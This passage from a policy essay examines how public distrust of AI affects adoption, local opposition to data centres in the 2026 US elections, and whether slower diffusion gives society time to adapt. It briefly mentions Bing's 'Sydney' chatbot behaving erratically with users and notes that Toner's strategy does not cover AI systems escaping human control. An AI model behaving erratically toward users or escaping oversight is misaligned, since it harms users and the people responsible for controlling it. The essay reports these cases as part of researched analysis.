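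### Drivers who ignore the algorithm

Behaviour at work can show what people do when following an AI affects their income, whereas surveys record the reasons they give afterwards. Liu, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, studied a large ride-hailing platform in Asia. An AI system recommended where drivers should go, to spread cars efficiently across the whole system, but drivers often ignored it. The researchers combined detailed records of individual tasks with surveys of drivers.

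Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time. They also tended to go where other drivers went, especially when unsure. Drivers copied others less and followed the system more if they were more experienced or if its advice had turned out well for them.

Some of this resistance may have been sensible. A recommendation that is best for the platform can send a driver away from a good fare, and a driver who refuses it for that reason isn't rejecting better advice out of aversion to algorithms. The study therefore shows resistance to an AI system in real work, but it does not separate distrust from a conflict of interest.

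How long distrust slows adoption depends partly on how people respond to good outcomes. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people became less willing to use a model after seeing it perform, but the drivers became more willing to follow the system when it worked well for them. This may be because a driver judges a recommendation by whether he gets a fare, while participants in a forecasting experiment see how far each forecast missed. If other workers respond as the drivers did, distrust will slow adoption most in the early stages, when few people have had good results and hesitant people can copy one another, and will weaken later.

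The platform had also introduced its system regardless of what the drivers thought, so a business survey would count it as a firm that uses AI. The drivers' distrust made them rely less on AI but would not change that count.

### How AI gets around distrust

People who distrust AI often encounter it because of someone else's decision. An employer can require staff to use it or build it into a task that can't be done without it. Across Edelman's five countries, 63% of managers used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 25% of other employees, so the people with authority over others' work also use AI more. Among Americans who distrust AI, 67% agreed that generative AI was being forced upon them. So did 48% of those who trust it, which suggests that the complaint is partly about having no choice.

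Formal orders may be less common than these answers suggest, at least in small firms. In a survey reported in MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19% of workers said adoption at their workplace was driven mostly by employees trying tools on their own, and 11% said it was driven mostly by guidance from the organisation. Workers can also get around a cautious employer. In Britain, 55% of employed people told the ONS they used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms reported using it. The two surveys do not match exactly, but some of the gap probably comes from people using chatbots their firms have never formally adopted.

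Software makers also add AI to products that customers already have. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* describes a Goldman Sachs survey in which 54% of business owners who used AI used features built into software such as QuickBooks and Microsoft 365. The owners had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are not typical. DSIT found that 27% of British firms using AI had spent nothing on it in 2024, and suggested built-in features and free tools as possible reasons. A distrustful user can avoid a separate AI product by doing nothing, but if a built-in feature arrives switched on, she has to notice it and turn it off. She also sees no human alternative beside it, and the meta-analyses found that people were less averse to an AI when they judged it on its own.

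Finally, firms use AI to make decisions about people who have no say in whether it is used. An applicant who would prefer a person to read her CV can act on that preference only by not applying. Among British firms using or planning to use AI, 26% overall and 53% of large firms named human resources as one of the areas involved. In Canada, the share of AI-using businesses with AI decision-making systems rose from 5.7% in 2025 to 13.7% in 2026, or from about 0.7% to 2.6% of all businesses. The Canadian figures do not show how many of those systems make decisions about people.

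Elected officials may find distrust harder to get around because they need the votes of the people who feel it. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) predict that governments will be slow to use AI simulations of the public when making policy, because AI is unpopular and an official who seems to hand a decision to a model nobody can explain risks losing support. They did not measure what officials do.

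### Illustration: a fifth off the growth rate

A simple model shows what a given amount of distrust would mean in time. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The logistic curve describes this pattern. If p is the share of people or firms using AI, then

rate of change of p = r × p × (1 − p)

where r sets the speed. The curve suits a technology that users pass on to non-users. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, cites a study of German, Austrian and Swiss firms in which AI spread in much this way, through neighbouring firms and business networks.

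On this curve, the ratio of users to non-users, p/(1 − p), grows at the constant rate r. At 5% adoption there is one user for every 19 non-users, and at 50% the two groups are equal. Going from 5% to 50% therefore requires the ratio to grow 19-fold, which takes ln(19)/r years. If r is 0.8 a year, that is 3.7 years. If distrust cuts r by a fifth, to 0.64, the same growth takes 4.6 years, about 11 months longer. Both the 0.8 and the one-fifth cut are illustrative assumptions.

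Real growth rates are similar. Fitting the same curve to the first and last figures in each series gives an r of about 0.5 for British firms and 0.65 for Canadian ones. These rates already include any effect of distrust. If distrust had cut the British rate by a fifth, the rate without it would have been about 0.63, and adoption would take 4.7 years to go from 5% to 50% instead of 5.9, so the delay would be about 14 months.

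For American adults, the upper limit of 16 points can replace the assumed fifth. If everyone who named distrust would otherwise have used AI, which is a generous assumption, personal use in November 2025 would have been 78% instead of 62%. NORC's figures for personal use between April and November imply an r of about 0.9, and at that rate the curve takes about ten months to go from 62% to 78%.

Distrust might also keep some people from ever using AI. Suppose r stays at 0.8 but a fifth of the population never adopts it. Reaching 50% of everyone then takes 4.0 years, only four months longer than before, but use never passes 80%. In the early years, this would be hard to tell from distrust that only slows adoption. The difference matters a great deal to the safety-margin argument, because slower adoption only gives people more time, while a permanent group of non-users would keep some activities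 free of AI indefinitely.

To estimate how much distrust actually reduces adoption, a survey would have to measure people's distrust before they adopted AI, track adoption by the same people and firms for several years, and record how useful AI was to each of them. Without the data on usefulness, a carpenter who distrusts AI and has no use for it would count as someone held back by distrust. The survey would also have to separate people who chose AI from those whose employer or software supplier chose it for them.

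Experiments could give better evidence of how much distrust slows adoption. A software company could switch on an AI feature for a random half of its customers and let the others opt in. The difference in use would show how much adoption depends on whether customers have to choose the feature. Some of that difference would come from inertia, so the company would need to ask those who declined why they did. Researchers could also compare the change in adoption after a well-publicised AI failure in one industry with the change in similar industries that the failure did not affect.

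Payment records could provide adoption dates that do not depend on anyone's memory. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* uses them to identify when small firms first pay for an AI service. But these records miss free tools and AI features inside other software, two of the main ways AI reaches people who never decided to trust it.

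## How does distrust become law, local vetoes and company caution?

Many people who disapprove of AI use it anyway, but they can slow its adoption as voters and neighbours. A nurse who drafts her shift notes with a chatbot may vote for a candidate who promises to halt data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models.

Political opposition can also affect frontier development more directly than a refusal to use AI. A county that rejects a data centre may delay the computing power for a developer's next model, whereas a person who avoids chatbots costs the developer one subscription.

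Disapproval can affect people with power in three ways. First, an engineer who thinks her company is taking risks is more likely to speak out if she expects a sympathetic hearing, and an official is more likely to open an investigation if voters will thank him for it. Second, companies make promises to appease the public, and employees, investors and regulators can later hold them to those promises. Third, councils refuse permits and legislators block bills that the industry wants, and companies may become more careful because they expect trouble, even if no measure passes.

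### What neighbours can veto

Officials and local voters have several chances to refuse a data centre because it needs land, water, electricity and permits, whereas a chatbot can reach people's phones without planning permission. Most Americans say they oppose having an AI data centre in their area. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 65% opposed one in their community (HotHardware, *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*). Two months later, Gallup found that seven in ten adults were opposed, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In NBC's exit poll at the November elections, the figure was 76% (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The exit poll covered only voters, so the rise in opposition may be smaller than it looks.

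Some of them could act on that view directly. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Voters sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two exceptions. Some results were not yet final when these counts appeared.

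The 41 measures ranged from bans to non-binding votes, and 21 were in Ohio. Somebody has to organise against data centres to get a measure onto the ballot, so opposition was probably already stronger than usual in these places.

Many objections to data centres have little to do with AI's judgment. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes worries about energy bills, health and the environment, alongside anger at the power of technology companies. Someone who objects to a higher electricity bill might object just as much to an aluminium smelter. But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that voters' views of data centres are linked to their views of AI. Disapproval of AI therefore probably adds to the opposition, but these polls cannot show how much opposition would remain if the data centres served another industry.

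### The Texas pause

Texas is a good test of whether public anger changes what officials will do. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, signed a 20-year tax break for large data centres in 2015, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development" (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). On 3 August 2026, three months before an election, he stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's electricity grid and ordered an audit of their power use, environmental impact and tax breaks, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them.

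There were also engineering reasons for a pause. Developers waiting for grid connections had requested 474 gigawatts, which Abbott put at about five times the grid's peak demand. But the timing and his earlier enthusiasm suggest he was also responding to rural communities that had begun to fight these projects.

The pause was weaker than it sounded. In August, Cobler's *Data center audit lacks specifics* (2026) reported that policy watchers doubted the audits would do much to curb growth. Critics cited in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) complained that Abbott's actions had no clear timeline and left out most mid-size projects. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials had to shut down the automatic system issuing them.

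Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted he would lift the pause right after the election. Ten days after the vote, his office told the environmental agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again.

Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on approvals until the legislature passes new protections. She has said she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. In *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, Zeitlin cites estimates of 25 gigawatts of projects under construction, 4.6 gigawatts with permits, and 90 gigawatts that companies have only announced or submitted for grid studies. A moratorium from January to the end of the legislative session in May would therefore mostly delay the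 90 gigawatts, some of which companies might never have built anyway.

Extending the moratorium is largely within a governor's authority, but ending the tax breaks and giving communities more say over projects will probably require the legislature, where Republicans still control the Senate. They may cooperate, since a majority of state senators have signed on to a bill that would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax abatements from September 2027. If it passes, it will be harder to undo than Abbott's pause, which his office ended with a single notice.

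### How high AI ranks with voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A widely held view changes policy only if enough people rank the issue high. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters oppose a data centre and 30 support it. If two opponents and five supporters would change their vote over it, a politician gains votes by approving it.

Before the 2026 campaign, very few Americans named AI as the country's most important problem. When Gallup asked, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer in its category for advances in computers and technology. By the autumn of 2026, polls' estimates of how much voters cared about AI depended on the question. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) had people rate each issue separately, while other pollsters asked for a single top issue.

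| Poll, autumn 2026 | What it measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | AI and data centres are the most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% | Cato Institute |
| NBC News | AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | 3% | Reason |
| Gallup | Rank of AI and data centres among 11 issues | 10th | Cato Institute |
| Pew | AI is very important to the vote | 44% (11th of 16 issues) | Pew Research Center |
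| Reuters/Ipsos | Limiting data centres is very important or the most important issue | 42% | CNA |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote | 56% | Nazzaro and Frazin |

Many voters now care about AI, but very few put it first. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). Voters may still connect AI with those issues, because their main complaint about data centres is the effect on electricity prices, which are part of the cost of living.

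An issue's low priority among voters matters less when almost nobody is on the other side. In Pew's survey, 43% of voters disliked it a lot when a political leader supported building data centres near them, and 3% liked it a lot. Among people planning to vote Republican, those who disliked it still outnumbered those who liked it by about three to one. A candidate who opposes data centres therefore risks few votes but may lose donations.

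Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertising about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such ads by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, so it has an interest in a high count. Estimates of the spending range from Tech Oversight's figure of about $60 million to the $140 million in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

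Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that were tough on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). It is much less clear that the issue of AI decided any of these races. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, called the election a referendum on President Trump and the economy. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still mostly voted Republican, as one would expect if the issue mattered less to them than party loyalty.

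Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". We would need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters to tell whether this position hurt the losers. If the share was similar, the figure is no evidence that it did. Democrats who made data centres the lead issue in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason magazine suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so Democrats had less to campaign on.

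If Reason is right, distrust had much of its effect before anyone voted. Politicians can change position because they fear an issue, even if few voters would have punished them over it. Some of the winners now treat the result as a mandate. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants the new majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and that Senator Ed Markey has promised subpoenas for technology executives. Believing they have a mandate makes it easier for them to act, whether or not AI decided any race.

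### Blocked bills and broken promises

Congress had given an earlier sign that the industry was hard to defend in a recorded vote. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill of many hundreds of pages that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a proposed compromise collapsed. Many senators were defending states' rights or children's safety, so public disapproval of AI was at most one cause. Still, the moratorium had passed the House as part of a much larger bill and found almost no support when senators had to vote on it separately.

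The vote left the states free to legislate. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers. Illinois reserved therapy for human professionals. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two state legislative sessions, though bills are easy to introduce. The dispute over who should regulate AI continued, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

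Company promises have been less reliable than these legal barriers. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google then decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge, citing global competition for leadership in AI. BP made a similar retreat in the oil industry, which has faced public pressure for longer. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030, but it weakened the target in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025, when investors wanted better returns.

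A promise can still do some good before a company breaks it. Google's pledge lasted almost seven years, and critics could point to its exact words when the company withdrew it. But both examples suggest that companies keep a commitment only while the pressure to keep it is stronger than the pressure from competitors and shareholders to drop it.

AI companies' political spending may be another sign of caution. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept of the two largest AI networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept links this retreat to public hostility to AI and data centres. That may be part of the explanation, but Miller and colleagues report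 that Public First, a network that supports stricter rules and has ties to the AI developer Anthropic, also largely stopped backing candidates directly. A company that campaigns more cautiously may also be no more careful about the models it builds.

### Reactors and genetically modified food

Distrust has stopped other technologies in some countries. A commentary in IPS Journal compares AI with nuclear power, which Germany abandoned after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and with genetically modified (GM) food.

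Germans had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s without ending the industry. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended that decision within days and took the oldest reactors offline. Two weeks after the accident, her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost six decades, to a coalition led by the Greens. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. The accident made a long-standing distrust of nuclear power matter more to voters just before an election, and the government had the legal power to close the reactors.

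No single disaster caused European resistance to GM food. The "mad cow" crisis of 1996 had damaged trust in food regulators, and in the late 1990s supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their products. National governments also had a vote on approving new GM crops. In 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing, and the EU approved no new GM crop between 1998 and 2004.

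Americans came to distrust GM food too, but it stayed on sale. The share who thought it safe fell to 37% in 2014 and 27% in 2020, while most of the maize and soya planted by American farmers was still GM. Distrust alone was not enough to keep GM products off the market. In Europe, governments and supermarkets also had the power to refuse them and a reason to do so.

Neither halt closely matched the danger. Fukushima showed that a nuclear operator and its regulator could badly underestimate a hazard, which was a fair reason to re-examine reactors elsewhere. But the hazard there was a tsunami, and Germany closed reactors that faced no tsunami risk while it continued to burn coal, whose air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. IPS Journal cites a survey in which about 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science regarded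 GM food as safe. Europe also kept importing GM soya for animal feed, so its resistance mainly affected uses that shoppers and farmers could see.

For AI, data centres come closest to these cases because they are visible and need permits. In most places, a developer needs no comparable permit to release a new model. A serious accident could draw public attention to AI as suddenly as Fukushima drew it to nuclear power, but officials would respond with whatever powers they had. If those mainly covered land, water and electricity, officials might restrict data centres even if the accident did not involve one.

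### A brake that cannot steer

The main objection to political friction is that it is indiscriminate. A moratorium on data centres delays the computers that read medical scans along with those that train the riskiest models. It could restrict ordinary use more than research, since a developer short of computing power might limit its customers' use before cutting its own research.

Opposition in one place can also move construction elsewhere. Analysts cited by the Free Press Journal expect tighter oversight of data centres rather than broad bans, and think projects might shift to other states. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, points to a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia. This example does not show that American opposition drove the investment abroad, but a company that cannot build in Ohio has reason to consider countries like Malaysia.

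Public opposition tends to block change more easily than it brings change about. A new law has to get through committees, both chambers and an executive who may veto it, while opponents can stop it at any one of those stages. Public anger helped to save the Affordable Care Act from repeal in 2017, although Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency. If the main danger is that companies are building AI too fast, this asymmetry favours caution, and even crude obstacles may help. Safety advocates disagree about whether to encourage such obstacles.

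Political obstacles may also slow construction by changing investors' expectations. In the days after the November elections, before Hinojosa took office, shares in the data-centre developer CoreWeave fell by almost 19% and those in Oracle by 9%, according to Zeitlin. If investors keep demanding higher returns to cover political risk, companies will have less money to build with, even in places that have passed no restrictions.

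But the asymmetry also hinders many of the rules that would make AI safer, because voters who dislike AI can stop a data centre by voting no but cannot write an audit standard that way. A law requiring independent audits of AI developers has to settle what the auditors examine, how much access they get, who pays them and what happens to a company that fails. Someone has to draft those rules, pass them and fund their enforcement, and the industry can fight them at every stage. In Washington, a Democratic Congress now faces a president who prefers self-regulation.

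## Does slower adoption buy useful time?

Slower adoption gives society more time to prepare for harms from widespread AI use, such as lost jobs and bad automated decisions. It protects much less against harms that a few attackers or a single developer could cause with a new model, because these can happen before the public has adopted it. Institutions have had a mixed record of using such time since 2023.

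### Why adoption might set the pace

The best-known argument that society will have time to adjust is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate inventing new methods, such as large language models, from turning those methods into products. They also distinguish one person's or firm's decision to adopt a product from diffusion, which includes changes to organisations, norms and laws. In their view, most of AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so its impact can arrive no faster than people and organisations change, which they expect to take decades.

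Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, economists found little effect of electric power in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways of hiring and training. AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

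Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the danger of more complex models. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

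This supports the claim that society will have time, but not that distrust provides it. Most of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from safety testing, regulation and the work of reorganising. They also do not want more delay. Narayanan summarises his policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion" in his World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*.

They also narrow the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they explain that slow diffusion is a reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, but not to expect little misuse. A hospital has to retrain staff and change its procedures before it benefits from AI, whereas a criminal can start using a new model the day it is released. The original essay also leaves out military AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*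 disputes the essay's premise that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

### What the time would be for

Governments and companies can try to control which AI models exist and who gets them. They can also adapt, which means reducing the harm that a given AI capability does once people have it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving him access to its computers. The company can keep staff contact details private, so he has fewer people to write to (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defence). It can put false documents on its servers, so a successful thief learns less (remedy).

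To adapt, people have to identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and check whether it works, then repeat the process as AI changes. Slower adoption by the public would help some kinds of work much more than others:

| Work | Example | Effect of slower adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Liability rules | Deciding who pays when an AI misreads a scan | Fewer disputes arise before the rules are settled |
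| Evaluation | Trials before AI takes over high-stakes decisions | Testers have longer before many people depend on the system |
| Retraining | Courses for workers whose tasks AI takes over | Fewer workers need new jobs at the same time |
| Defences | Repairing hospital software; screening orders for synthetic DNA | Little, because attackers need not wait for anyone else |
| Alignment research | Training AI systems to act as people intend | Little, unless developers also build new models more slowly |

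The speed of adoption can matter even if the total change is the same, because retraining courses have limited places. If courses can take 100,000 workers a year and AI displaces 300,000 in one year, two thirds of them have to wait, and some may leave work for good. If AI displaces 100,000 a year for three years, the courses can take everyone.

Some of this work would also end the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of registered drones in the United States rose rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. Hospitals that hesitate to use AI because nobody knows who is liable for its mistakes would likewise have less reason to wait once legislators had used the delay to settle the question.

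The time available to prepare defences against attackers is measured differently. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls it an "adaptation buffer". It starts when experts can clearly foresee that AI will soon have a dangerous capability, and ends when models with that capability are widely available. If experts foresee the capability a year before the first model has it, and such models are widely available six months after the first one, the buffer is 18 months.

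The buffer eventually runs out because a given level of performance quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. Toner writes that a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. In the meantime, she suggests, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power companies and other critical services improve their cybersecurity. She says she is not an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

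Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying their wide release. Neither requires the public to be reluctant to use AI. Distrust could help if it led to laws that made developers release models in stages, but it could also waste the buffer if it kept a hospital from using AI to find flaws in its software. The buffer may also be short, because Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Toner thinks the strategy could fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she does not offer it as protection against AI systems that escape human control.

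### If people buy less AI, do developers build less?

Public reluctance could slow frontier development by reducing the sales that help pay for new models. For that to happen, investors would have to respond to lower revenue by offering less money or asking for higher returns. Developers and cloud companies would then order fewer chips and build fewer data centres, leaving less computing power for training a year or more later.

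The effect can weaken at each of these steps. Investors are betting on sales many years ahead and may overlook a bad year. The largest technology companies can also pay for data centres with profits from advertising and other businesses. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of roughly $400 billion, about 30 times OpenAI's revenue of around $13 billion. Not all of that spending was for AI, and OpenAI is only one seller, but the comparison shows that investment far exceeded sales. Both AI revenue and capital spending then rose steeply in 2026, so even if distrust prevented some sales, demand was still growing fast enough to attract investment.

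Weak demand could even help research in the short run, because a developer that has already paid for its chips can train models on any that customers don't need.

Because computing power grows so fast, a cut in investment may also gain little time. Suppose a developer's computing power would triple every year, but weak demand keeps it 10% below that path. The developer then reaches each level about five weeks late. Even if its computing power were 50% below that path, the delay would be less than eight months. A lower growth rate would matter much more. If computing power doubled every year instead of tripling, three years' growth would take 4.8 years.

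Some evidence from another industry suggests that trouble in the market can affect research. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. But that was a response to legal risk, which can threaten a company with very large losses, and reluctant customers may have less effect. In AI, the fall in data-centre shares after the November elections suggests that investors also respond to political risk, though a few days of share prices cannot show whether companies will build less.

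Adoption could also affect frontier development through what developers learn from it. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. Later that year, some of them wrote a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue there that building AI able to do virtually everything people can do will require a long process of trying it in the real world. The forecasters think that automated research inside AI companies could produce such AI much sooner. *Lab vs. Life* describes this as a contrast between development in relative isolation and a constant exchange between research and use.

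If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people who decline to use AI also slow the development of frontier models, but society would have decades to adapt even without that delay. If the forecasters are right, each month of delay is much more valuable, but public reluctance adds very few, because developers can use their own models to build the next ones.

### Falling behind the frontier

A common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If a hospital had just learned to manage models capable of two-hour tasks and then stopped learning for a year, it would face models capable of 16-hour tasks.

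More generally, if society is L months behind the frontier in learning to handle AI, then

gap = 2^(L/4)

where the gap is the ratio between the length of tasks the newest models can do and the length society has learned to handle. A lag of two years gives a gap of 64. For American adults, the generous estimate of the delay caused by distrust was about ten months, which would multiply the gap by nearly six.

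A large gap is most dangerous if adoption then happens suddenly. A firm that has refused AI for two years may give in when its competitors cut their prices, and its staff would start with a very capable system without having learned from mistakes on weaker ones. Slow adoption could also leave the public with little idea of what developers have built. The two sides in the joint statement disagree about almost everything that comes later, but both think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it teaches people about AI's strengths and weaknesses. Both also think that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

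But the factor of eight would be right only if society learned about AI solely by using it. Even if most people have never tried a new model, a regulator can test it and its developer can publish what it knows about the model's faults. This is why both sides in the joint statement support independent audits and more openness from developers. There is also less to learn than the factor of eight implies. Models that can do tasks eight times as long do not necessarily need eight times as many safeguards, and some old safeguards, such as limiting which files a program can open, still work.

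Fast progress can be a reason for slower adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a new technology that may turn out to be harmful after some industries have become unable to stop using it. A technology that improves faster does more damage if this happens, and its long-run gains are so large that a short delay gives up relatively little. In the model, it is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually and, except perhaps at the start, more slowly when it improves faster.

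### Faults that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many industries have adopted the technology. Developers often assume nearly the opposite, that learning depends on use. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing successive models to the public and learning from how people use them, rather than first perfecting a very capable model in private.

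Several well-known faults support this approach. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected people to exchange more than a few messages with it. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures before release. The public found both problems soon after release.

Gans adapted the economists' argument to this kind of learning. In his model, society can adopt AI in two periods, and if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. For an illustration, suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that harmful AI does damage of 3 per period, and that there is a 30% chance that AI is harmful. Society values the second period at 90% of the first. The expected net benefit over both periods is then:

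| Adoption in the first period | If society can stop using AI | If society cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Full | 0.73 | 0.19 |

If society can stop using AI, full adoption is best because it reveals any harm in time for the second period. This can hold even when full adoption has an expected loss in the first period. With a 40% chance of harm, that loss is 0.2, but the information gained raises the overall expected value to 0.34. If society cannot stop, adopting AI in about 60% of the economy is best because that gives a fair chance of discovering any harm without committing the whole economy to it.

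The choice between the two models therefore depends on the hazard. Researchers can run a controlled trial to measure whether an AI model helps novices make a biological weapon without releasing it. The effects of years of chatbot use on students are much harder to study in a laboratory, and by the time schools know what chatbots do, they may find it hard to stop using them.

Even when a fault can be found only through use, a small trial may be enough to find it. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 will occur about ten times in a trial of 100,000 conversations. Extending the trial to 100 million conversations would expose many more people to that fault, and developers would learn little more about it. The larger trial might reveal much rarer faults, though, since one that occurs once in 100 million conversations has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in the smaller trial.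 In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments, rather than a pause, to find harms while they can still be limited.

Current distrust does not prevent this kind of learning from consumer chatbots, which already have hundreds of millions of users, but it could in specialised fields. If every hospital refused a diagnostic system, nobody would learn how it fails with real patients. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which developers gradually widen access to a new model. This offers much of the same protection as public reluctance, but also lets developers choose the first users and monitor the results.

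### Countries that adopt faster

Edelman's comparison of China and the United States suggested that distrust is much lower in some countries than in others, so the more trusting countries might pull ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, and that this strongly affects their power and growth. The United States could therefore develop the best models and still lose some of the advantage to a country that used them better.

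*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, applies this worry to security, arguing that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. That is a good reason for governments to use AI in cyberdefence, but a much weaker one for schools or welfare offices to hurry. However, people who distrust AI may not distinguish between these uses, and a water company with wary customers and staff could put off tools that would protect it.

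How far a cautious country falls behind depends on how long it waits. If AI takes decades to transform an economy, as electricity did, a delay of a year or so is unlikely to decide which country leads. A later adopter can also learn from the mistakes of earlier ones, if they report those mistakes and the harm does not spread. If AI soon begins to speed up its own development, a short delay could matter much more, but the lead would then depend more on laboratories than on ordinary users.

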